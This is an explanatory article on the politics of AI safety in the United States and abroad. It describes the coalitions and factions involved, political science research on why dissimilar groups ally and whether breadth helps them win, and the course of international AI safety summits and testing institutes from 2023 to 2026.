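# Political coalitions in AI safety: how a broad advocacy alliance forms, stays together and fractures

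## What is a coalition in AI politics, and who is in it?

AI politics is the contest over which laws, orders and agreements will govern the building and use of artificial intelligence. It became a mainstream subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the United States it has never followed party lines for long. Groups with quite different worries or hopes about AI join up to pass or defeat a particular bill, and often separate afterwards.

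A coalition is a set of separate organisations that coordinate on a political goal while keeping their own aims and leaders. Two groups that lobby for the same amendment without coordinating are not a coalition. The sociologists Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, use nearly the same definition, distinct organisations pooling resources for a shared goal, and note that some coalitions last for a single event while others become named alliances. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 political science articles from 1985 to 2023 and found that most scholars define coalitions by what groups do together, not merely by what they agree on.

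A movement is wider than a coalition. It includes individuals as well as organisations, and its members don't have to agree on any text. Many people in the AI safety movement have read about extinction risk for years but never contacted a legislator. A party runs candidates and needs positions on everything from tax to war. AI coalitions include members of both major American parties, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* warned in August 2026 against expecting clean Republican and Democratic platforms on AI. A loose network consists of people who share funders, conferences and online forums but don't need a joint goal.

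### Blocking and enacting

Members of a blocking coalition agree only on stopping a proposal, while those of an enacting coalition agree on the text of a law and work to pass it.

The standard example of a blocking coalition in AI politics is from July 2025, when allies of the White House tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, a proposal known as the moratorium. Steve Bannon, the nationalist broadcaster, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, two of the most left-wing senators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An example of an enacting coalition is the supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. *The Night Before Preemption*, a November 2025 essay by Leicht, describes a growing safety movement that recruited lawmakers and allies,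 and a mixed opposition that formed against the bill and stayed together. The governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, but its supporters still count as an enacting coalition because they were trying to pass a law.

*Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 states, found that groups join coalitions more often to get something adopted than to stop something. That may be surprising, because blocking looks easier. But these coalitions tend to have ten groups or fewer, and ten like-minded groups can probably agree on a text more easily than Bannon and Warren could.

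The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want one national set of rules instead of fifty. Opponents object that Congress hasn't written one, so preemption would replace state laws with very little. After Congress refused to pass the moratorium, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatens to withhold federal broadband money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states, while Bannon called it unenforceable.

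### The actors

People in AI politics use the same words to mean different things, which makes the actors hard to tell apart at first. *The AI Factions*, a field guide to AI politics that Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute updates regularly, listed four meanings of "safety" in September 2026. Some people mean preventing human extinction. Others mean freedom from biased and discriminatory systems, or protecting children. Many technology investors take it to mean regulatory capture, in which big firms use regulation to shut out small ones.

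Safety advocates are the people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces them to a 1990s mailing list of techno-optimists, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky called for superhuman AI as fast as possible. He now wants development shut down. Much of the advocates' money has come from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $530 million to the cause since 2016. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that the same grantmaker funds. Safety advocates also bring technical expertise and the backing of famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They disagree about how much to ask for, with some wanting binding rules on the most capable models and others an immediate halt. They also disagree about Anthropic, a lab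 that seven former OpenAI staff founded over safety worries. Some see it as hypocritical, while others see it as the best hope.

Safety advocates have lacked a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total since the start of 2025, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. But Leicht, who has argued for a truce between safety advocates and their opponents in the technology industry, expects advocates to lose influence over their own allies as voters and politicians notice AI more and act on it, because the advocates' requests are narrow and technical and angry voters can choose among many other anti-AI laws.

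The AI ethics community works on present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. It formed in the mid-2010s around research that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. One of its leading figures is Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020. Its members want rules for systems already in use, and they fear that talk of extinction will use up the attention and political will needed to pass those rules. They bring scholarship, civil-rights credibility and a record in government, where the Biden White House drew on their work for its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They have no election money. Their quarrel with safety advocates is partly about temperament. Justen observes that the ethics camp has merged into a wider left-leaning crowd that despises AI products, whereas the typical safety advocate likes technology and enjoys riding in driverless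 taxis.

The central issue for open-source developers is open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Open-source developers want to keep that freedom and fear laws that would hold them responsible for what others do with their work. They have engineering knowledge and the standing that comes from giving their work away. But they disagree about what their slogan, "democratize AI", means. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses it to mean deregulated open source, while Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, uses it to mean public ownership and access.

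Startups and their investors share the fear of capture and also fear having to follow fifty different state rulebooks. Their political wing is the Tech Right, whose best-known figures are Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They argue that regulation entrenches the incumbents and helps China. Their main asset is money, much of which flows through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United ruling, which gave corporations and unions the right to unlimited election spending, according to the textbook publisher OpenStax. Leading the Future, the Tech Right's main super PAC, had disclosed $75.8 million by September 2026, 99% of it from four people and one company. Investors also offer expert talent and economic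 credibility, but Leicht points out that this differs from durable political power, since investors don't bring voters the way the Christian right and the jobs populists do.

Labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, are on both sides. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for safety rules. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and Meta has built its own network, worth more than $110 million. Labs want freedom to build and sell. They have also gained a hearing as experts because they know more about their systems than any legislator does. Leicht thought they were risking their standing as experts by staying quiet about preemption in late 2025, since safety advocates could blame them for Brockman's money and the Tech Right could accuse them of secretly favouring regulation.

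Only governments can make law, and they are no more united than the labs. The White House wants American dominance in AI, but by March 2026, as voters grew restless, the president had also taken up child safety and the cost of electricity, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The states want to keep their own powers, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against preemption in 2025. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), many of the main players want to believe two contradictory stories about AI, one about the need to slow down and cooperate worldwide and the other about the need to beat China at full speed.

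Unions want to protect jobs and pay, and they bring members who vote, but their positions on AI differ by trade. Building workers want the construction jobs that data centers provide and oppose any pause on building them. Teachers' and professors' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC hostile to the AI industry. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over consent and payment for the use of their work as training data. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not united these groups behind a single position.

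Child-safety groups have a cause that few politicians dare oppose and that already has support from both parties. Lawfare cites the partnership of Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. They agree that companies should answer for harm to children. Fairplay and Encode want a legal duty of care and age checks. Digital-rights groups in the same debate, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, fear that age checks would make people prove their identity to use the internet.

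Populists bring votes and anger to the coalition. Those on the left care more about who holds power over AI than about what the technology might do. They treat deepfakes, surveillance and job losses both as real harms and as ways to recruit people to a larger fight about wealth, and many of them want to pause data center construction. Sanders warns about the dangers of AI itself, but Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* portrays him as an exception on a left that mostly dislikes the technology and ignores it. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes right-wing populists as fearing for workers, families and local communities and distrusting a small, unaccountable elite. Their proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where the obvious remedies conflict with Republican habits. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* lists the competing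 impulses: small government, suspicion of technology companies, American jobs and national strength. It is also unclear who speaks for these voters. Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that protests against data centers, says it represents Trump's base, but conservative outlets disown it and people close to the administration told Axios that it has no influence there.

### Six factions, or two sides

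Gage's field guide, updated on November 6, 2026, three days after the midterm elections, sorts all these people into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists (on the left), MAGA Populists (on the right) and Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Gage groups people by belief, so labs and unions are not factions of their own. Brockman's money falls under the Tech Right and Anthropic's under AI Safety.

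The news outlet Transformer, which tracks election spending on AI, sorts the super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". In the guide, Gage objects that these labels hide the factions. "Pro-safety" covers the Public First network, which runs largely on Anthropic's money, supports candidates of both parties and wants binding rules for the most advanced models. It also covers Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and want to make AI-industry money toxic. Because Anthropic is part of the AI industry, on a strict reading these two groups are campaigning against the Public First network's main funder. Three of the six factions also had no super PAC money in 2026, so a classification based on super PAC spending leaves them out.

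The objection seems mostly right. The two labels are of little use for guessing who will still be together at the next vote, although two sides do form when Congress holds a yes-or-no vote on a question like the moratorium.

The six-way map also reflects a particular viewpoint. The Higher Ground Institute (2026) runs a "Progressive AI Lab" and writes for campaign managers and organisers, and the AI Populists are the faction closest to those readers. Justen instead describes four main camps and leaves out the China hawks, because nearly everyone in Washington invokes "beat China", often to support opposite policies. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an earlier essay on Schneier on Security, describes three. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* starts from roles (researchers, labs, legislators, investors), whereas Gage starts from beliefs. *The AI safety debate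 is confusing*, a guide by McQue (2026) for the broadcaster NPR, also rejects the idea of two opposing sides.

The table gives each actor's usual position on three issues. "Frontier safety rules" are legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as publishing a safety plan. The open-weights column is the least certain, because several of these groups have hardly engaged with that issue.

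| Actor | Frontier safety rules | Open weights | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | For; **divided** between rules and a halt | Wary; **divided** | Against, unless strong federal rules come with it |
| AI ethics community | For regulation, with present harms first | **Divided** | Against |
| Open-source developers | Against duties on those who publish models | For | **Divided** |
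| Startups and investors | Mostly against | For | For |
| Labs | **Divided** | **Divided** | **Divided**, often silent |
| White House | **Divided** between racing China and keeping control | For | For |
| State lawmakers | **Divided** | No common position | Mostly against |
| Unions | No common position | No common position | Mostly against |
| Child-safety groups | Secondary to duties towards children | No common position | Mostly against |
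| Left populists | For, among wider curbs on corporate power; **divided** on whether advanced AI is a real threat | **Divided** | Against |
| Right populists | Increasingly for, vague on detail | No common position | Against, in open conflict with the Tech Right |

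## Why do unlike groups join forces, and does breadth help them win?

Political scientists have spent about forty years trying to explain alliances between groups that dislike each other, and they disagree about what holds them together. Broad alliances won more often in several large datasets but less often in parts of others. None of the main studies has cleanly separated the effect of a broad coalition from the effect of backing a popular proposal.

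### Pooling resources at the price of compromise

The oldest explanation is that groups join forces to pool resources. A partner may bring money, staff, expertise or ties to a friendly senator, and Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) add political intelligence to the list. In return, each group gives up some control over what it asks for.

Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, proposed that an organisation weighs how much an alliance would improve its chances, compared with lobbying alone, against the damage to its separate identity. Identity matters because a nonprofit has to show donors what it alone has done. Hojnacki tested this against groups' actual decisions and interviewed their representatives. Joining looked worthwhile when the alliance already had a member that others saw as pivotal to success, or when the opposition was strong and organised.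 It did not look worthwhile for a group with a narrow interest in the issue, or one whose potential partners had little to offer.

Kevin Hula's 1999 book *Lobbying Together* added that members contribute very unequally. A few lead, some do a specialised job, and the rest are "tag-alongs" who mostly lend their names. Thomas Holyoke's work is more about compromise. Groups with different positions have to bargain to reach a common one, and the further apart they start, the more each has to give up.

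If groups join coalitions to pool resources, weak groups should join more often than strong ones. Pritoni and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on why groups join, and 11 of the 12 tests of this idea supported it. But 5 of 7 tests supported the opposite idea, that stronger groups join more. Both can be true if a group needs some minimum of staff and money before it can take part. The idea that groups ally with others like themselves had weaker support, in 7 of 11 tests, partly because groups form "strange bedfellows" coalitions when the politics of an issue makes them useful.

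### What politicians infer from an unlikely alliance

Coalitions also give politicians information. A legislator often doesn't know how people at home will react to a bill. A legislator who gets a letter signed by ten software companies learns only what software companies want. A letter signed by a software company, a union and a church is more informative, because these groups answer to different people and usually disagree. Any one of them would probably have refused to sign if the bill were bad for it. They also had to spend time and make concessions to agree on the text, which makes the letter harder to fake.

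In *Networking vs. Allying*, Mahoney (2007) combined this signalling motive with pooling and interviewed 149 lobbyists on 47 issues in the United States and the European Union. Formal coalitions were much rarer in the EU. The interviews suggested that democratic accountability may explain the difference, because officials who don't face voters have less use for proof of broad support.

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) applied both motives to groups that lobby for poor Americans. In the years before the 1996 welfare reform, these groups made up for their lack of money by working with very different partners, changing partners from issue to issue. Some anti-abortion groups, for instance, sided with liberal defenders of welfare because they feared that benefit cuts would lead to more abortions.

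*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) gives a less flattering account. In its model, two groups with moderately different aims want a policymaker to replace the status quo. Each can pay for a study of whether a proposal works and choose whether to show the result. Competition forces groups that lobby separately to reveal what they know. Groups in a coalition back a single proposal and can withhold an unfavourable study, because the policymaker can't tell whether they withheld a study or never carried one out.

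Suppose the policymaker starts out 25% confident that the proposal is good. With the values Dodyk uses for illustration, one favourable study raises this to 60%, and two raise it to about 87%. One favourable and one unfavourable study together raise it to only about 33%. Now suppose the policymaker will act if their confidence is above 45%. If the coalition's first study is unfavourable, it can commission another and, if that one is favourable, show only that. A policymaker who knows that coalitions do this will be only about 51% confident after seeing a single favourable study, but will still act. Had they seen both studies, they would have refused. A policymaker who needs 70% confidence is better protected, because the coalition then has to find two favourable studies. So a joint letter doesn't guarantee that the signatories have checked each other's claims, and they may have agreed to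 keep quiet about the awkward ones.

### Shared beliefs

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, first published in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, is about alliances that last a decade or more. Sabatier sorted political beliefs into three layers:

- **Deep core beliefs** are about basic values and human nature, such as how much liberty to trade for security. They almost never change.
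- **Policy core beliefs** apply those values to one field. They cover how serious a problem is, what causes it, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. People revise them rarely, usually after a shock such as a disaster or a change of government.
- **Secondary beliefs** are about details, such as the size of a fine or which agency enforces a rule. People trade these away fairly readily.

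Sabatier expected members of a lasting coalition to agree on the policy core and bargain over the details. On this view, the alliance between safety advocates and the AI ethics community is weaker than it looks. Both want government to regulate AI companies, but they disagree on a policy core belief, namely which harms are most serious.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle argued that allies didn't need to share any beliefs. His 1983 example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because it shut down their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers quietly supplied money. The two groups never had to meet, so they weren't necessarily a coalition.

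In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI, casting worried safety advocates as the Baptists and lab executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison is a fair warning about motives and a reason to read bills closely, because a commercial ally will want the version that costs its rivals most. But it doesn't show that a rule is bad, since almost every law benefits some company and is open to the same charge.

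### How large should a coalition be?

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a coalition should be only as large as it needs to be to win. If 100 legislators divide $1 billion by majority vote, each member of a coalition of 51 gets about $19.6 million. Adding 24 more members cuts each share to about $13.3 million without changing the result. Riker derived the principle for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, members can compensate each other with side payments, and everyone knows how many votes it takes to win. When the count is uncertain, sensible leaders recruit more members than they expect to need.

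Riker's theory fits AI lobbying only loosely. Lobby groups don't vote, and if a law makes AI safer, a new ally doesn't shrink anyone's share of the benefit. But a new ally may want a clause added or removed, which can leave the other members less say over the text. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, nearly twice the majority that Riker's theory predicts. That vote is weak evidence against the theory, though, because senators who join a side that has already won take almost nothing away from it.

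The theories have different implications for an AI safety coalition:

| Theory | Prediction for an AI safety coalition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling (Hojnacki, Hula, Holyoke) | Safety advocates, who have expertise but no mass membership, seek allies with voters and accept weaker or different text in return | They win allies with voters without changing what they ask for |
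| Signalling (Mahoney, Phinney) | One unlikely ally moves undecided legislators more than several extra safety groups do | Legislators respond to the number of signatures, whoever signed |
| Hidden information (Dodyk) | When labs and advocates lobby jointly, legislators hear less about the flaws in their shared proposal | Joint lobbying brings out unfavourable evidence too |
| Advocacy coalition framework (Sabatier) | Groups that agree on who should govern AI stay together over several bills; groups that agree on one detail separate after the vote | Groups with opposed policy core beliefs cooperate for years |
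| Bootleggers and Baptists (Yandle) | Companies support safety rules that burden their rivals more, and drop out when the burden shifts to them | A company keeps supporting a rule that hurts it more than its rivals |
| Minimum winning size (Riker) | Leaders stop making concessions to new members once passage looks safe | Leaders keep weakening a bill to attract allies they don't need |

### Does breadth go with winning?

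*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) is the most direct test. It studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and compared the mix of interests in each coalition with how far it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on high-salience issues, but the pattern reversed on low-salience issues. Junk argues that politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that pressure from rivals gives members of a mixed coalition a reason to set aside their disagreements. When few groups are watching, a mixed coalition still has difficulty cooperating and gains little from its diversity.

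Salience normally means how much voters and politicians notice an issue. Junk measured something narrower, the amount of lobbying activity on it. By that measure, an obscure tax clause can be highly salient if fifty trade associations are fighting over it. The battle over preemption is probably salient by both measures, but a technical standard for testing AI models may be salient by neither. Junk did not show that diverse coalitions do better whenever an issue is in the news.

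In the US Congress, diverse support seems to help a bill get committee consideration. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz, in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, describes an analysis of groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committee chairs, who have time for only a few bills, favoured those with supporters from many industries and causes. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things equal, and contributions from the supporters' political action committees made no detectable difference. Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled the branches of government, because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Lorenz gives the example of the 2017 Republican tax cut, which passed with fewer organisations supporting it than opposing it, but with more varied supporters.

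Getting through committee isn't the same as becoming law, and the data came from a nonprofit that tended to track prominent bills. California's records are better on both counts. Committee staff there write analyses of each bill and list who sent letters for and against it. A dataset published in 2026 draws on more than 250,000 of these analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, before the state's fights over AI. It gives each side of a bill a diversity score:

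$$D = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of groups on that side that are of type $i$, such as businesses, unions or local governments. The score is 0 if all the groups are of one type and 0.75 if they are split evenly among four types.

Bills with more diverse support passed the legislature more often. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible diversity score went with 20 to 25% higher odds of passing, so realistic differences between coalitions mattered less than that. Each supporter above the average raised the odds by 1 to 3%, so 7 to 22 extra supporters had as much effect as moving from no diversity to the maximum. This effect of size conflicts with Lorenz's result. Bills whose support was both very large and very diverse gained less from each.

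Groups representing racial minorities did worse than others in coalitions that were both large and diverse, but this penalty disappeared in coalitions whose members had often taken the same side before. Two California police reform bills, both opposed by the same powerful police unions, illustrate this. One had 66 supporting organisations of six types and failed, while the other had more than 200 of eight types, including allies with a longer record of agreement, and passed. However, other differences between the bills may explain the outcomes, and the dataset counts all organisations that wrote in on the same side as a coalition, even if they had no contact with each other.

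### Agencies and mixed results

Much of AI policy will depend on the detailed rules that agencies write after a law passes. US agencies publish a draft rule, collect comments, and must respond to them in the final version. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar examined comments that coalitions had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) that plagiarism-detection software found phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule. This method detects very small changes, and even five words can decide who has to comply.

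Agencies took more language from coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisations, such as an advocacy group and a business. Coalitions that mixed Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage. Dwidar thinks that mixing kinds of organisations produces better information and gives busy officials a reason to trust it. Coalitions were also more influential when they were larger and better funded, and when the issue drew little attention.

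Dwidar's result on salience is in tension with Junk's, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Junk compared diverse with uniform coalitions at each level of salience, whereas Dwidar found that coalitions in general had more influence over obscure rules. Still, diversity helped on average in Dwidar's data, and most agency rules are obscure. The most likely explanation is that officials reading comments want usable text that will withstand a court challenge, and have less reason than politicians to fear voters. Because these unelected officials also responded to diverse alliances, Mahoney's explanation for why European coalitions are rare is incomplete.

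In Dwidar's other 2021 article, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, groups speaking for the most disadvantaged people gained influence from coalitions with diverse members and money, but not from coalition work alone. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations under review at the White House budget office. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A coalition of businesses and charities may therefore owe its success to the businesses rather than to its breadth. Dwidar's finding that agencies did not favour business-dominated coalitions is some evidence against this, but it comes from a different stage of the process.

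A broad coalition can also put politicians off. In *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*, Love found that Democrats in Congress were less likely to cosponsor a bill when an ideologically diverse coalition supported it. An endorsement from Bannon may make a Democrat suspicious of a bill.

### Who does the work?

A broad coalition may have only a few active members. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied 171 groups in 74 US health-policy coalitions. They asked 95 congressional staff members which groups they dealt with regularly and trusted, and scored each group's partisanship by the difference between Republican and Democratic answers. A representative of each coalition named its real leaders. The average coalition had about 14 of the 171 groups as members and fewer than four leaders.

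Heaney and Leifeld found that members were more likely to lead in coalitions that crossed party lines. When the standard deviation of members' partisan scores was one point higher, the odds that a given member would be a leader were about 30% higher. On that estimate, the odds in an average coalition were roughly twice those in the least mixed one. Members who already worked together in other coalitions were also more likely to lead, although that result depended on which other factors Heaney and Leifeld included. Variety in age, budget or type of group made no difference.

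Heaney and Leifeld point out that a coalition's representative may simply notice work more when it comes from an unusual partner. They also measured how hard groups worked, not whether their coalitions won. The mixed coalitions they studied often contained fairly similar groups. One of the most diverse consisted of business associations and insurers, including the US Chamber of Commerce and Blue Cross Blue Shield. Some leaned more Republican than others, but they had lobbied together for years. The study is therefore weak evidence of how hard Bannon and Warren would work for a shared bill.

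### How far the results carry over to AI

Findings from health policy may generalise to some extent, since Heaney and Leifeld cite a later survey of 84 randomly chosen coalitions in which those working on health did not differ significantly from the rest in size, number of leaders or perceived effectiveness. Generalising to AI is harder because many of its groups are only a few years old and mostly lack the history of cooperation that helped in California and in health policy. Political spending on AI is also different. Lorenz found no effect from PAC contributions, which federal law caps at a few thousand dollars per candidate per election, but there is no good reason to assume the same of a super PAC, which can spend tens of millions threatening a legislator's career.

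Findings about how coalitions pass laws may not apply to coalitions that try to block them. Lorenz notes that defending the status quo is easier when all legislation is hard to pass, so a blocking coalition can win without persuading many people. Dwidar (2025) gives the example in *Power to the Partners* of Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a bipartisan alliance that defeated a state constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022.

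Even if broad AI coalitions always won, breadth might not be the reason. Popular proposals attract varied supporters, so a coalition may be broad because its bill already had good prospects. Groups may also build their widest alliances for bills that are in trouble, which would make breadth look less useful than it is. Some coalitions win because officials already agreed with them. Early studies found either no relationship between coalition lobbying and success or a negative one, and Pritoni and colleagues still describe the results as contradictory.

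Researchers can't assign allies to bills at random, but they can use the order of events to judge whether a coalition's breadth helped it win. It probably did if undecided legislators took the coalition's side soon after an unlikely ally joined and cited that ally as a reason. If legislators had already made up their minds, the new ally was probably joining the winning side.

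## How did governments and labs come together in 2023, and what happened next?

The first broad alliance on AI safety formed within about six months in 2023, before most voters or legislators had a view on it. It brought together safety advocates, the heads of the leading labs and several governments, especially Britain's. They agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that governments should be able to test it, but almost nothing they agreed to was binding.

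### From one sentence to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement included no law, regulator or deadline, so executives competing to build the technology could sign it along with people who wanted them to stop.

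Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street six days before the statement. Eight days after it, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, although his government's "pro-innovation" white paper had proposed no new AI law that March. The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and South Korea hosted a second one in Seoul in May 2024.

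| Agreement | Who signed | What they took on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Several hundred researchers, executives and public figures | Nothing beyond the sentence itself |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study the risks together and meet again |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU, with the leading labs; not China | To work towards government testing of models before and after release |
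| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including one Chinese lab, Zhipu | To publish a safety framework, set limits on acceptable risk, and hold back any model they couldn't keep within those limits |

None of the four carried a penalty. The last went furthest, because a company that keeps the promise may have to give up a product, but each company sets its own limits.

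Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes to test models for dangerous abilities, but neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. The British one grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department.

The binding requirements came from an order President Biden signed two days before Bletchley. The order put safety and security first among eight principles, called for standardized evaluations of AI systems, and required developers of the very largest models to give the government their safety test results.

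The 2023 alliance included both China and the United States, but it lacked many of the groups that matter in later coalitions and had almost no members who could mobilise voters. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 unions, charities and digital-rights organisations wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity dominated by big technology companies. They objected to the guest list and to an agenda that favoured distant risks over harms to people at work and in the welfare system.

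### Why expert briefing worked, and why it may have stopped

In 2023 the alliance didn't need voters. Leicht's essay *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the 2025 Paris summit, describes the alliance's method as lining up independent experts to talk to the main decision-makers. Politicians urgently wanted someone to explain AI and readily admitted they didn't understand it. Few people could explain it well, so those who could were able to add their own policy recommendations. Leicht's main example is Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly and then backed both the institute and the 2023 summit.

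Leicht gives two reasons why the method stopped working. Politicians came to think they understood AI, often overestimating how much they knew, and stopped asking for neutral introductions. Advisers then had to argue for one policy over another, which, like any lobbying, takes allies and political capital.

Experts also stopped looking neutral. In 2023, an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big tech, because neither had heard the issue argued before. After the fight over SB 1047, an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken. By then Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, and a clever new framing couldn't easily overcome their suspicion that it was what Democrats had wanted a year earlier.

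According to Leicht, advocates had no other political support to rely on. Safety rules polled well, but voters ranked them far below their top concerns. Republicans punished the cause as a Democratic one, while Democrats didn't campaign on it. Quiet deals between the parties are another option, but they tend to work only for policies that cost little, and many safety proposals are expensive or look like a handicap in the race with China.

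A reader commenting on the essay cites a precedent, the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. Scientists had relied on their expertise to argue for a ban. Then equally qualified scientists questioned whether it was feasible or useful, which weakened both the proposal and the public image of scientists as objective. AI researchers were similarly divided from the start. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the talk of extinction.

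Full dissents from Leicht are hard to find. The nearest is *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Whittlestone thinks political interest rises and falls, and that it is reasonable to assume some decision-makers would care more if they had better information. Whittlestone accepts that informing them has limits, and also recommends that advocates propose measures that genuinely serve a government's other goals, such as better monitoring of AI or preparation for cyberattacks. Advocates can also draft policies in advance, ready for when an incident renews politicians' interest. Both writers think argument alone isn't enough, but they differ on whether the demand for experts will come back.

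Another, simpler explanation for the decline is that the politicians changed. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Trump won the presidency that November. Leicht acknowledges the swing against Democrats and technology regulation but gives more weight to the method's weaknesses. With only two governments to compare, it's hard to separate the two explanations. A new president who had never heard of AI safety might have been as easy to brief as Sunak was.

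### Paris, New Delhi and the new names

France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone cites the change of name and Vice President JD Vance's remark there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," as the best illustration of how far interest had fallen. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

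The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security, an objection closer to one a safety advocate might have made. Because the statement contained little about catastrophic risk, the refusals harmed the safety agenda less than Vance's speech did.

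Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The AI ethics community therefore lost more from the change than safety advocates did. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It continued testing models before release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI had given CAISI access since 2024, and many of the other leading labs joined them in 2026.

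Leicht had warned advocates against this kind of relabelling, arguing that politicians would notice that a "security" agenda had the same contents as the old "safety" one. The warning is fair for lobbyists, but in this case governments chose the new names themselves, and the change gave officials who disliked the word "safety" a way to keep the testing.

India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi in February and called it the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The American endorsement is weak evidence of renewed interest in safety, because the declaration consisted of voluntary initiatives and was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

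### The American return to testing

Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new term, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. His administration changed direction about fifteen months later. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in software, and strictly limited its release. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that the administration sped up its work on AI security after that warning.

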